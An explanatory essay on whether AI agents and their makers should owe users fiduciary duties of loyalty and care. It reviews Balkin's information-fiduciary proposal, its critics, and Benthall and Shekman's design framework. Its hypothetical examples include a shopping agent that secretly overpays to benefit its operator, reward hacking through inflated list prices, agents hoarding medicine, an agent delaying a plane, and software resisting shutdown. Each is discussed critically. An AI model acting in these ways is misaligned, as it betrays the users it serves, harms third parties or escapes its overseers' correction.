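# Fiduciary AI: should AI agents owe their users duties of loyalty and care?

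## Fiduciary duties and Balkin's proposal for digital companies

A fiduciary is a person or company legally required to act with loyalty and care toward people who have entrusted it with power over their interests. Trustees, lawyers and doctors are fiduciaries. For more than a decade, American legal scholars have debated whether companies that hold personal data should be fiduciaries too. The same question arises for AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, such as making purchases and bookings with the users' money.

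Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give an example in which a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item for under $500 and may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. A human agent who did this would have violated the duty of loyalty.

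### Loyalty and care

The user in this example is the principal, the person to whom a fiduciary owes its duties (many writers say "beneficiary"). The duty of loyalty requires the fiduciary to serve the principal's interests rather than its own or a third party's. Riedl and Desai also describe a buyer's agent who is given $10,000 to buy 100 widgets, finds them for $9,000, bills the principal for the full $10,000 and keeps the difference. The agent has breached the duty even though the principal paid no more than expected, because everything the agent does on the errand must benefit the principal. The duty of care requires the knowledge, skill and prudence that the role demands. A shopping agent that stopped at the first shop and never found the $425 offer might fail in its duty of care without being disloyal.

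A loyal agent does not have to choose the lowest price. Suppose a principal allows up to $100 for a delivery that must arrive by 10 a.m., and the agent pays UPS $95 when the Postal Service would have charged $75. If the agent had reason to doubt that the Postal Service would deliver on time, Riedl and Desai think the choice is reasonable and within the agent's authority. Unlike the extra $25 in the shopping example, which bought the user nothing, the extra $20 bought the principal some reliability.

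Both duties are broad standards, and courts and legislatures have developed them into narrower rules for particular fields. Benthall and Shekman (2023) call these rules subsidiary duties in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to building AI for operators who already owe fiduciary duties. One of them, the prudent investor rule, defines care for trustees who manage money. It began in an 1830 American case as a preference for regular income over speculation. Lawmakers later rewrote it to fit modern portfolio theory, so what care requires has changed with expert opinion.

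Writers differ more over what loyalty requires. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law, defines an agent as someone who acts on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". That wording supports an obedience model, in which the loyal agent follows the principal's instructions. Because instructions always leave gaps, the law also gives the agent implied authority to do whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to need. In the best-interests model, the fiduciary uses discretion to serve the principal's interests, as a trustee does when choosing investments that the beneficiaries never see. Benthall and Shekman adopt the best-interests model for AI systems.

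The two models lead to the same conclusion about the $450 purchase if the obedient agent takes "less than $500" to include an unspoken wish not to overpay. They differ if the user, for their own reasons, tells the agent to buy from the more expensive seller. An obedient agent does so, while an agent with a best-interests duty has at least some reason to object first.

Most fiduciaries owe their duties because of a position they hold, such as trustee, company director or a client's lawyer. Courts also find fiduciary duties in the facts of a relationship that has no such label, for example where an adviser has cultivated another person's trust, claimed expertise and become someone on whom that person relies completely. A legislature can also create a new class of fiduciaries by statute, and most of the proposals for digital companies are for a statute of this kind.

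### Two justifications

Ordinary parties to a contract may look after their own interests. The more common reason for holding fiduciaries to a stricter standard is that the people they serve are vulnerable. Tamar Frankel, as summarised by Benthall and Shekman, calls the root of the relationship "entrustment". A patient gives a doctor power over their body, a client gives an adviser power over their money, and whoever holds the power can use it against the person who gave it. Paul Miller similarly points to the gap in knowledge and power between the two sides. Scholz (2021) builds on both and concludes that companies should owe consumers fiduciary duties that boilerplate cannot waive.

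The law and economics scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel explain fiduciary duties without appealing to morality. On their contractarian view, the contract between principal and agent has gaps because it would be too expensive to negotiate every choice the agent will face or to watch the agent make it. The duties of loyalty and care fill those gaps with the terms the two sides would have agreed on if bargaining had cost nothing. A court applies those terms when it later reviews what the agent did. The agent gives up some profitable opportunities and charges more for the service.

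The secret purchase at $450 is wrong on either view. The user gave the agent power to choose and spend but could not see the offers it passed over, and the company used that power for its own benefit. On the contractarian view, the user could not have written a clause against every possible side deal, and a user who had thought of this one would have refused it or asked for something in return.

The justifications lead to different conclusions about that last possibility. If a company gives the agent away free and says openly that sellers pay for placement, a contractarian may see a fair bargain in which users pay through slightly higher prices. Someone who bases fiduciary duties on users' vulnerability will doubt that people who cannot inspect the agent's choices know what they are agreeing to. Much of the later dispute over social media is about the same doubt.

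### Information fiduciaries

Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale Law School, bases his argument for fiduciary duties on vulnerability. Ian Kerr in 2001 and Daniel Solove in 2004 had already applied fiduciary law to digital privacy, but Balkin's was the version that reached Congress. *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014) starts with lawyers, doctors and accountants, who must use what their clients tell them to the client's advantage and may not disclose it against the client's interest. Balkin calls anyone in that position an information fiduciary.

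Balkin (2015), in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, argued for treating online companies as fiduciaries because their users are in a similar position to a professional's clients. Clients cannot easily monitor a professional, they depend on the professional's expertise, and the professional encourages their trust. Online services also invite trust while keeping their operations secret, and users cannot tell what will happen to their data later. Balkin does not think consent can solve this. In *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* (2018), he points out that people constantly give off traces, such as their location or typing speed, that look harmless individually but become revealing in combination, so a person who clicks "agree" cannot judge the value of what they have handed over.

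Balkin argues that digital companies owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Care and confidentiality require a company to secure its users' data and share it only with others who accept the same obligations, so that the duties "run with the data". Loyalty forbids a company from advancing itself at its users' expense, and Balkin considers it a breach to use their data to addict or manipulate them.

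Balkin applies these duties to the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018. A data scientist used a personality quiz to collect data on 300,000 Facebook users and their friends, an estimated 87 million people, and a political consultancy used the data to target advertisements. Balkin thinks Facebook violated all three duties because it failed to vet its partners, did not hold them to obligations like its own, and let them manipulate its users for profit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gives an example closer to the shopping agent. Under information fiduciary rules, a business that gives travel directions could not secretly route a customer past another business that had paid it to do so.

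Balkin limited the comparison from the start. "Facebook is not your doctor or lawyer," he writes in the 2018 essay, and its duties should be narrower, fitted to the service and to what its users reasonably expect. Collecting data and showing targeted advertisements in return for a free service is not in itself a breach, though he admits it creates a perpetual conflict of interest. He wants to stop companies from acting like con artists, who win trust and then profit by betraying it. The duties he proposes also apply to personal information, so on a strict reading they would cover the $450 purchase only if the company had used what it knew about the user to bring it about.

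Balkin was drawn to fiduciary law largely because of the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech from government restriction. A company can argue that a law against disclosing or selling data restricts its speech. Balkin answers that a stranger who hears your secret in the street may publish it, but your doctor may not and has no constitutional right to. If an online service holds its users' secrets as a doctor does, the government can regulate what the service does with them.

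Balkin extends the reasoning to police searches. Under the third-party doctrine of *Smith v. Maryland*, people largely lose their constitutional protection for information they give to someone else. Balkin proposes that courts treat information fiduciaries differently, so that the government would need probable cause or a warrant to get at least some of the data they hold.

### Khan and Pozen's objections

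Balkin's proposal met little resistance at first. More than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill based on it in December 2018, and even Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had made supportive remarks. Lina Khan and David Pozen, both then at Columbia Law School, set out to challenge this consensus in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They agreed with Balkin that online platforms did harm that called for legal intervention, but thought he had chosen the wrong remedy. In the longest reply, *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch (2021) mainly wanted to keep the model under consideration rather than promote it.

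Khan and Pozen first argue that a duty to users would leave Facebook's directors with divided loyalties. Facebook is a Delaware corporation, so its directors must pursue stockholder welfare, and addictive use and inflammatory posts increase revenue. Khan and Pozen consider several solutions, which Tuch describes in detail, and find only one that needs no reform of corporate law. Under it, the duty to users would give way whenever it seriously threatened the firm's value, and they say a duty that weak is hardly fiduciary.

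Tuch thinks they have confused directors' duties with the company's. Corporate law places duties on directors, while Balkin would place duties on the company. Vice Chancellor Laster, a Delaware judge, restated in a 2024 stockholder's suit against Zuckerberg that directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Directors must also act within the law, and Delaware courts regard a director who knowingly makes the company break it as disloyal, even if the breach is profitable. If a statute obliged Facebook to protect its users, the directors' own duties would therefore push them to comply.

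Banks already operate under this arrangement. Goldman Sachs, another Delaware company, manages more than $1 trillion for customers to whom it owes fiduciary duties, and Tuch finds no court or regulator that has seen a conflict between those duties and the ones its directors owe to stockholders. When the online toy seller eToys went bankrupt and sued Goldman for breaching a fiduciary duty over its share offering, the bank did not argue in its appeal briefs that the duties conflicted, though that argument could have helped its defence.

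In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), Balkin also calls his model fully consistent with directors' duties. Khan and Pozen had earlier reported, from conversations with him, that he expected to have to curtail some of those duties. The objection fails as a matter of law, but the commercial pressure behind it remains, since directors often own stock and a breach may cost less than compliance. Tuch acknowledges this pressure and proposes better detection and heavier sanctions.

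Khan and Pozen's argument about advertising is stronger. They write that Facebook's only paying customers are advertisers, which leaves it little economic reason to put users first, and they doubt that fiduciary law can allow a fiduciary whose livelihood conflicts so sharply with its principals' welfare. Tuch replies that temptation is often the reason for imposing the duty. Investment banks hold secrets that they could trade on, and a senior Morgan Stanley banker once said of his profession, "We are all totally conflicted", yet the law still treats such banks as fiduciaries in many of their dealings. If strict duties would reduce Facebook's income, Khan and Pozen have a reason to support them, since they want its business changed.

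This is a good defence of strict duties. Balkin's are mild on this point, since he opposes a ban on targeted advertising, but he predicts in his 2020 essay that the fiduciary model will transform existing business models. Tuch admits that advocates have not specified how far the duties reach or how strict they would be. Richards and Hartzog (2022), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, make a similar complaint about the scholarship on loyalty and propose a duty that users could not waive. The objection still applies to Balkin's version. Duties strict enough to protect users may end much of Facebook's advertising, and looser ones that leave it alone may change little. The problem would be milder for an AI agent whose users pay for it directly.

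Khan and Pozen also think that comparing digital companies to doctors and lawyers stretches fiduciary law. A doctor has to know about a patient's body to treat it, but Facebook could run a communications network without tracking people across the web. It also offers them no professional judgment about their affairs. Clients understand and approve the core terms on which a lawyer acts, whereas surveys suggest that over two-thirds of Facebook's users do not know that the company collects data to classify their interests and traits.

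Defenders have mostly answered by loosening the comparison. Solove writes on the blog TeachPrivacy that Khan and Pozen took the idea far too literally, and that he had meant to borrow and adapt concepts from fiduciary law. Haupt (2020), in *Platforms as Trustees*, prefers trustees to professionals as the model, and Tuch prefers financial conglomerates. Grimmelmann, in *When All You Have Is a Fiduciary*, finds that fiduciary principles suit only some of what platforms do, such as collecting data. Tuch adds that a legislature doesn't need a strong analogy to create the duty by statute. That seems right, and it means the difficulty is mainly for judges who would have to extend existing doctrine without a statute.

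Informed consent is a harder problem. Fiduciaries in other fields get around many conflicts of interest by obtaining the client's informed consent, and Tuch expects that digital companies would do the same if the ordinary rules applied to them. The surveys are a reason not to allow this, because users who don't know about the profiling can't give informed consent to it. Balkin avoids the problem by making the duties apply whatever the company's privacy policy says. This departs somewhat from traditional fiduciary law, in which clients can often agree to a conflict.

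Khan and Pozen's remaining objection is political. They fear that a fiduciary statute would "cannibalize rather than complement" stronger reforms, such as breaking up dominant platforms or banning particular ways of earning revenue. They object specifically to the "grand bargain" that Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed in 2016, under which companies that volunteered to be information fiduciaries would gain protection from many state privacy laws. In an interview with Andy Fitch (2020), Pozen called this a raw deal for the public, given what California and the state attorneys general had already done.

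Pozen also doubted that the proposal would bring any constitutional benefit to offset the loss. He read *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* as a refusal by the Supreme Court to treat professional speech differently from other speech. Even in the cases most favourable to Balkin, courts stressed a close personal relationship, which Facebook does not have with its billions of users.

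Balkin replies that reformers must pursue several kinds of reform at once, because competition law alone may leave threats to privacy untouched or make them worse. A dozen small social networks could exploit their users' data as readily as one large one. His 2020 essay also offers another constitutional way to impose fiduciary duties. Online platforms have broad legal immunity as intermediaries, which in Balkin's view goes further than the First Amendment requires. The government could therefore make that immunity conditional on platforms accepting fiduciary duties, interoperability with other services, and official inspection of their algorithms. This approach does not depend on comparing Facebook to a doctor, though courts would have to accept the conditions.

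Tuch expressly leaves the displacement argument aside, and Pozen grants that in theory the two kinds of reform could go together. Pozen's argument is a forecast about politicians, supported mainly by the light touch that made the proposal popular and by Zuckerberg's interest in it. Nobody has refuted the forecast, and legal argument is unlikely to. Its most concrete part, the loss of state privacy law, depends on the statute's wording, since Congress could impose the duties and leave state laws in force.

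## Benthall and Shekman's six steps for designing fiduciary AI

Benthall and Shekman write for operators that already owe fiduciary duties, such as investment advisers who now serve clients through software. The dispute over Balkin's proposal, by contrast, is about which companies should owe these duties. Benthall and Shekman use "fiduciary AI" to mean a system that upholds its operator's duties but has none of its own.

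Benthall and Shekman list questions for designers and auditors of fiduciary AI, arranged in six steps: context, identification, assessment, aggregation, loyalty and care. The order matters because a designer can't assess the principals' interests before knowing who the principals are. Benthall and Shekman expressly take no position on whom the law should bind.

Benthall and Shekman write that because the law is unsettled, using the list is "necessary at best, and never sufficient" for compliance. A future statute could define a safe harbour, meaning a level of conduct that counts as compliance. They also concede that perhaps no design fixed in advance could be enough, since courts review a fiduciary's conduct afterwards and judges differ. They built no system and ran no experiment, and Shekman's summary of the paper leaves applying the model to future work, so it is not yet known whether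 following the steps produces a more loyal product. Researchers at New York University are also still studying how to verify that AI systems comply with fiduciary duties, according to the Information Law Institute's *AI and Accountability* page.

An earlier paper, *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020), proposed a similar idea for assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Aguirre and colleagues ask designers to eliminate clear conflicts of interest, such as recommendations that earn the maker money, and to tell users plainly about any that exist. Benthall and Shekman read this as a duty to disclose conflicts, with no outright ban. That is a fair account of the minimum, but Aguirre and colleagues have little faith in disclosure alone, because companies bury notices in terms of use that nobody reads or show them so often that people dismiss them. Aguirre and colleagues would prefer that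 makers earn money from people using the assistant, for example through a subscription or the price of a phone, rather than from what the assistant does.

### Context and identification

A fiduciary's duties cover only part of a person's life, so a designer begins by identifying the context in which those duties apply. Benthall and Shekman recommend describing it with Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. In this theory, society consists of contexts, such as medicine or education, each with its own purposes, roles and norms. The theory is mainly about privacy, and its norms specify who may send which information about whom, to whom, and on what terms.

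For the shopping agent, the purpose is to get the user suitable goods on good terms, and the roles are buyer, seller and buyer's agent. A sensible norm would let the agent give the seller a delivery address but not the user's $500 limit, which the seller could use to hold out for a higher price.

Richards, Hartzog and Francis (2023), in *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty*, similarly limit the duty by the user's "exposure", which is roughly what the company can see about the user and which of the user's choices it controls. Google would not have to remind Android users to brush their teeth, though a dental health app might. Neither could sell what it knows to insurers who would use it against the user.

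A general-purpose agent makes this step difficult because it may buy groceries, medicine and shares, and different norms apply to each. Its designer would have to answer the questions separately for each kind of purchase, or restrict what the agent can buy.

Identification means deciding who the principals are and whether some take priority. Benthall and Shekman say designers have to find the answer in the legal and social context, because they can't get it from engineering. The shopping agent's user is the obvious principal, but if the agent's operator also runs a marketplace, the sellers are customers too. The designer must then decide whether the operator owes the sellers anything and whether buyers come first.

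Whether someone is a principal affects how the system responds to their orders. In one of Benthall and Shekman's examples, a medical AI serves patients as its principals and simply obeys the staff who run it, who are not principals. Obeying principals or getting their consent is not enough, because the system's design can influence what people ask for and agree to. The best-interests model, which Benthall and Shekman take from *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, calls for some judgment instead. For instance, an email provider might briefly keep deleted messages in case the user deleted them by accident. A shopping agent could hold a large order for a few minutes before making it final.

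### Assessing a user's interests

The designer has to work out only what is good for the user as a shopper, which is easier than working out what is good for the user in general. Benthall and Shekman express the task in the mathematics of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system to choose actions that earn reward:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + β E V(s′) ]

Here s is the present situation, such as the offers available and the money left, and a is an action, such as buying now or searching further. The reward r(s,a) is the action's immediate benefit. E V(s′) is the expected value of the situation that follows, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later benefits count. V(s) is therefore the best total the user can expect from the present situation on. If r measured the user's interests correctly, a loyal agent would always take the action that achieves this maximum.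 In practice the designer has to estimate r, and the agent acts on that estimate.

One way to estimate it is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that would explain people's behaviour. But many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A user who buys an item for $450 when another shop has it for $425 may like the seller, want faster delivery or not have seen the cheaper offer. Even a reward function that scores every outcome the same fits the purchase, because it makes every choice equally good.

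*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a designer doesn't need to resolve this kind of ambiguity if all the plausible answers lead to the same outcome. Here the outcomes differ, because the agent should go back to the $450 seller if the user likes that seller, and to the cheaper shop if the user missed its offer. Watching more purchases of the same kind may never show which is true.

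People also act against their own interests, and some want a fiduciary for that reason. Clicks and consent are even worse evidence, because the system can influence them. A system trained to maximise clicks can learn to present choices in ways that obtain uninformed consent, even if nobody intended it. Benthall and Shekman therefore advise against updating the estimate continuously from live users. Aguirre and colleagues have more confidence in behaviour. They think the assistant would ideally learn a user's values from "revealed preferences", those shown by the user's choices, and ask for input when needed.

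The alternatives also have faults. Designers can ask people what they prefer, but the answers change with the wording, especially when a choice is described as a possible gain or a possible loss. They can measure well-being with surveys, but whether someone is happier this month is weak evidence of whether they bought the right laptop. The law can also define a standard interest. For example, the prudent investor rule lets trustees focus on risk-adjusted returns. Benthall and Shekman expect designers to combine these sources.

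A similar "prudent shopper" rule might have the agent seek the lowest total price for adequate quality. It would catch the secret $450 deal, but it would not account for a user who gladly pays more to boycott a particular shop. Benthall and Shekman see the same problem in trusts, where a trustee need not sell shares in businesses that a beneficiary opposes on political grounds. Setting such preferences aside may suit a pension, but it suits shopping poorly, because much of the agent's job is to serve odd personal preferences.

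### Patience and paternalism

The value of β, the user's assumed patience, can by itself determine what the agent buys. Suppose the agent can buy a cheap fridge that saves the user $100 today, or an efficient one that saves $150 on electricity, counted as a single sum five years from now. If β is 0.9 a year, the later saving is worth 150 × 0.9⁵, or about $89, and the agent buys the cheap fridge. If β is 0.95, the later saving is worth about $116, and the agent buys the efficient one.

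Benthall and Shekman suggest that a fiduciary AI might make this change deliberately. It could learn a person's reward function at one level of patience and then give advice based on a higher one, much as a financial adviser nudges a client to think about retirement. They cite Puaschunder, who argues that a data fiduciary may have a duty to be more patient than its principals.

Whether this is loyalty or paternalism depends on what is wrong with the user's own choice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefit has a reward of 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing each reward by one plus the number of steps until it arrives. Before joining, the plan is worth −1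 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. Once exercise is the next step, it is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home without using the membership.

An adviser who holds this person to the plan can at least appeal to a preference the person had. Someone who discounts at a fixed 0.9 per year has no such inconsistency, because their ranking of two options doesn't reverse as time passes. Buying them the efficient fridge imposes the designer's level of patience, which looks like paternalism. Even the gym case is unclear. Skalse and Abate note that the "best" course of action no longer has a single meaning when preferences reverse over time, so a designer has to decide whether to side with the person's earlier wish to join or their later wish to go home.

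Advice is easier to justify than action. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, thinks a fiduciary agent should act as a trusted adviser, not a moral authority. It could tell a user about vaping products and warn of the risks, but refuse to help with something illegal or highly unethical. The shopping agent could likewise show the user both fridges and the saving from each, but it would need a stronger reason to buy the efficient one without asking.

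### Aggregating several users' interests

A shopping agent with a million users has a million principals, and if two of them want the last item at $425, it can't get it for both. A designer could combine all the users' reward functions into one, but results in social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision, limit what such methods can achieve. Benthall and Shekman cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies to voting rules that select one winner from people's rankings of the options. Every such rule lets one voter dictate the result, allows only two possible outcomes, or sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences.

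Suppose nine colleagues tell a shared agent to buy whichever coffee machine gets the most first choices. Four put machine A first and three put B first. The other two prefer C, then B, then A. If everyone is honest, A wins with four votes. If C's two supporters pretend to prefer B, it wins with five votes, and those two avoid the machine they like least. The agent then buys B based on false information about what its principals want.

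Benthall and Shekman suggest separating assessment from aggregation, so that people don't report their interests to the same process that settles conflicts between them. This works only to the extent that the designer has other evidence of those interests, which has the weaknesses already described. They also mention approval voting, in which each person accepts or rejects each option, as less open to manipulation.

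Another way to ease the problem is to use a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. The agent might rank one outcome above another only if it is better for at least one user and worse for none. It could then reject a plan in which both users pay $450 and nobody gets the cheaper item, without judging whose $25 matters more. It would still have to give the item to one of the users, and the partial ordering doesn't determine which one.

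The duty of impartiality in fiduciary law, which applies to trustees and company directors, offers some help. It allows a fiduciary to favour one beneficiary over another, but not out of self-interest or favouritism. The shopping agent could give the item to whoever asked first or needs it soonest, but not to a user because their subscription is about to lapse. The rule limits the operator's reasons more than its results, so an auditor would need a record of those reasons. How to choose between two users with equally good claims remains unsettled. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) sets out a detailed fiduciary account of AI assistants and also leaves conflicts between users to later work.

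### Loyalty

Once the designer has estimated the principals' combined interests, the system has to serve them. For this step, Benthall and Shekman borrow the "loyalty two-step", which Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards devised for privacy legislation. It consists of a general rule against conflicting with the principals' best interests, plus subsidiary duties for situations where betrayal is most likely.

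Richards and colleagues describe the general rule as broad and flexible but relatively weak. It allows a company to profit from its users as long as the company's benefits are not out of proportion to the users' risks. The operator of the shopping agent could argue that an extra $25 is a modest price for a free service. A subsidiary duty that banned the operator from accepting sellers' payments for placement would rule out that defense.

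Benthall and Shekman treat the general rule as a matter of training, in which the designer uses the estimated interests as the reward and the system learns to maximise it. They warn that an incomplete estimate can be very costly. An agent rewarded only for low prices and quick delivery would give up the right to return a $400 item to save a dollar. Subsidiary duties can help with such gaps. Under a duty of disclosure, for example, an agent that detects a situation its reward function doesn't cover could stop and ask the user.

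Lange thinks loyalty concerns the people who control the system more than the system's behaviour. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture she profits from has breached her duty even if the venture succeeds, because her judgment was conflicted. By the same reasoning, an operator that takes payments from sellers but trains its agent to ignore them still has a conflict, which could affect its decisions every time it retrains the agent. The operator must eliminate the conflict if it can. Otherwise it must neutralise the conflict, for instance by separating the staff who handle revenue from those who design the agent, and if that fails it must stop the activity.

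Defining loyalty as optimisation leaves a gap, because an auditor who checked only what the agent bought could approve an operator with a standing conflict of interest. Benthall and Shekman list "no conflicts of interest" among the possible subsidiary duties for AI assistants, which leaves room for a stricter check, but they don't develop the idea.

### Care

Benthall and Shekman expect the duty of care to cover known AI failures as professional standards develop. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way the designer didn't intend. A shopping agent rewarded for large discounts might choose goods with inflated list prices. Another is distributional shift, in which a system faces conditions unlike those it was trained on, such as a sudden shortage.

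Their main example is an invented social media company, Zmeta, on trial because its service is addictive and harmful. Its lawyers argue that the company acted in good faith because it took time spent on the service as a sign that the service was good for users. A court might apply a "prudent user rule", modelled on the prudent investor rule and informed by research on addiction and well-being. Under that rule, treating engagement as a measure of users' interests would be negligent, even if the company believed the measure was accurate.

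Lange would probably treat Zmeta as a case of disloyalty. In this account, relying on user satisfaction is at first a failure of care, because satisfaction is an imperfect measure of people's interests. The reliance can become disloyal if the company knows about the flaw and doesn't fix it because doing so would reduce engagement. Engagement measures tied to revenue create a conflict of interest from the start. The prudent user rule has the practical advantage that a court needn't establish the company's motives.

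Benthall and Shekman also apply the duty of care to inductive bias, the assumptions a learning system relies on when its data are insufficient. Designers often leave these assumptions at default settings. In Bayesian terms, the system starts with a prior probability and adjusts it by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the data fit one answer than the other. When the ratio is close to 1, the result depends mostly on the prior. Their example is a hiring system that has little useful data about an applicant from a small minority.

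The shopping agent has the same problem if it must guess whether an unusual customer would accept a refurbished phone. If the designer's default probability is 0.2 and the likelihood ratio is 1.1, the prior odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.1 gives odds of 0.275, which is a probability of about 0.216. With a default of 0.5, the same data would give about 0.524. An agent that acts on the likelier answer would buy a new phone in the first case and a refurbished one in the second, so its choice depends almost entirely on a default that the designer may never have considered. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a duty of care could standardise such assumptions for each context.

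### Is fiduciary AI enough for alignment?

AI alignment is the problem of designing AI that acts in line with people's intentions. Benthall and Shekman maintain that fiduciary AI is sufficient, but not necessary, for alignment. They consider fiduciary AI stricter than alignment because it also confines the system to a narrow role and can limit the data it collects. It is easy to accept that fiduciary AI isn't necessary, since a translation tool can do what its user wants even though its operator owes no fiduciary duty, but it is doubtful that fiduciary AI is sufficient for alignment.

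Benthall and Shekman describe alignment in terms of the intentions of "principal users", but an agent acting in a user's best interests may deliberately depart from those intentions, for example when the user insists on the more expensive seller. If alignment instead means serving users' interests, a careful operator can still misjudge those interests. Benthall and Shekman note that the law does not hold company directors liable for a good-faith decision merely because it turned out badly. An operator held to a similar standard could fulfil its duties even if its agent misjudged what the user needed.

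Harm to other people is a bigger difficulty. In Shekman's summary, the system must put the principal's best interests, within its context, "ahead of anyone else's". Many accounts of alignment also include society. Lange cites one by Gabriel and Keeling in which the parties are the AI system, the user, the developer and society. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user has accidentally arranged an anniversary dinner with his wife and a dinner with a visiting secretary-general for the same evening. A loyal AI solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane.

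Aguirre and colleagues reply that true loyalty reflects the user's own values, including concern for others, and that an assistant could be required to give other people's interests some minimum weight. They admit that an assistant that adopts its user's values would not restrain a user whose values are bad. Riedl and Desai would train agents to be loyal except where an action breaks the law. But many harmful actions are legal. During a shortage, for example, thousands of loyal shopping agents could each buy a little more medicine than their users need and leave none for everyone else.

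Benthall and Shekman could answer that the norms of the context should forbid this. In a footnote, they also suggest that designers might consider effects on other people when combining interests, but they leave that to future work. Their insistence on a narrow role removes some dangers, since an agent that can only shop can't delay a plane. But it doesn't prevent the hoarding, because buying medicine is part of the agent's job.

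## Who would owe the duties when an AI agent acts for a user

The duties of loyalty and care could fall on the AI agent itself, on the developer that trained its model, or on the deployer that offers it as a product. Most writers would assign them to a company, but they disagree about which one. The choice matters most when the developer and the deployer are separate firms. For example, a start-up might build a shopping agent on a large AI lab's model, and a user who overpays by $25 cannot tell which company caused it.

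### Why not the software?

Under current American law, the software itself cannot owe the duties. The Restatement (Third) of Agency calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which can be neither principals nor agents. Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that the Restatement qualifies this statement with "at present", and that some scholars would extend agency law to programs as they become more autonomous.

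Some companies would welcome the law treating software as independent of them. After Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to offer, Air Canada in effect argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline liable. Desai and Riedl (2025) call the argument predictable in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, a longer treatment of the subject than their *AI Agents and the Law*. They expect companies to try harder to limit their liability the more the law treats software as independent.

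A duty placed on software would also be hard to enforce. Agency law controls human agents through incentives, monitoring and penalties, and Kolt finds that all three work badly on programs. Fines, prison and a bad reputation do not deter a program. Designers could make it value its own money, but its interests would then compete with the user's, which is the problem agency law is meant to solve. A program that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Incentives also can't prevent the many failures that come from incompetence.

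Kolt is less pessimistic about monitoring, because software can record everything it does and researchers can run experiments on it that they could not run on a person. Still, people can't keep up with agents that work at great speed and scale, and watching every step would defeat the purpose of delegating. Kolt's other doubts are mostly reasons to place the duties on companies, which, unlike AI agents, have money and reputations to lose.

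Balkin and the legal scholar Ian Ayres reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". Much of the law depends on what a person knew or intended (fraud, for example, requires an intent to deceive), so a company might escape liability by giving a person's job to software. According to Marks's summary in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, they propose that courts apply objective standards instead of looking for intent, including fiduciary standards where an AI system performs a fiduciary's function. A company would then owe at least as much care when it uses an AI agent as when it uses a human one.

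### Developer or deployer?

Several companies may control one agent. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues describe a trainer that makes the model, a host that runs it, and an agent developer that adds tools and instructions. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, neither of whom has direct access to the other's thinking. With an AI agent, these companies shape its reasoning directly, and the user sees none of this.

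A deployer can do this through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with each request and that the user usually can't read. Riedl and Desai note that the rules OpenAI published for its models in February 2025 rank the companies' instructions above the user's. In one example from those rules, a store's assistant declines to sell a competitor's product and offers the store's own. That is reasonable for an assistant that openly represents the store, but a shopping agent that followed similar hidden instructions while claiming to represent the buyer would be disloyal.

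A developer can cause a similar loss through training. In an example from Desai and Riedl, an agent pays $350 for a phonograph that another seller offers for $300, because its training in harmlessness leads it to prefer a seller committed to ending animal cruelty. The developer earns nothing from the choice, but Desai and Riedl still regard it as a loyalty problem because the user paid $50 extra for a value that someone else chose.

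Lange would assign the duties according to control. A company that sets the training objectives would owe loyalty in how it sets them, while a company that monitors and revises the system would owe care. Companies that share control would share the duties. This is fair to the companies but hard on the user, who would have to find out which company did what. Cheong and colleagues observe that, without internal records, the same bad result could be explained by carelessness, recklessness or a deliberate trade-off.

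Marks places the duty on the deployer because it offered the product to the user. This gives the user one company to hold responsible. Agency law has a comparable rule for human agents, under which an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. A deployer could likewise be responsible for the model it chose and then recover its losses from the developer. Kolt would also consider who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to pay for it, which may favor holding the developer responsible when the deployer is a small firm.

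The hardest case is a user who downloads an open-weight model (its trained parameters are available to copy) and runs it at home. Lange leaves this case open. If duties depend on control, the developer should owe little after the download, because it can neither see the conversations nor change the copy. But if training had made the model favour certain sellers, the copy would still favour them. Product liability, which makes companies pay for harm from defective products, seems to fit that problem better than a continuing duty of loyalty. A user who starts offering the model to customers becomes a deployer and should answer to them.

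### Lange's argument

Lange draws on business ethics and fiduciary law to argue that companies owe duties to people who use their assistants over long periods. Lange offers this as a conclusion about how companies should organise themselves, not as a scheme of legal liability. In this argument, "developer" means whichever company has the relevant control.

Lange begins with the developer's discretion over how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes. The developer's decisions affect users' mental health, judgment, time and attention. Users can't adequately protect themselves because they have no access to the training data, the tests or the plans for revision. They can change their settings or leave, but neither option lets them find out whether the system is serving their interests.

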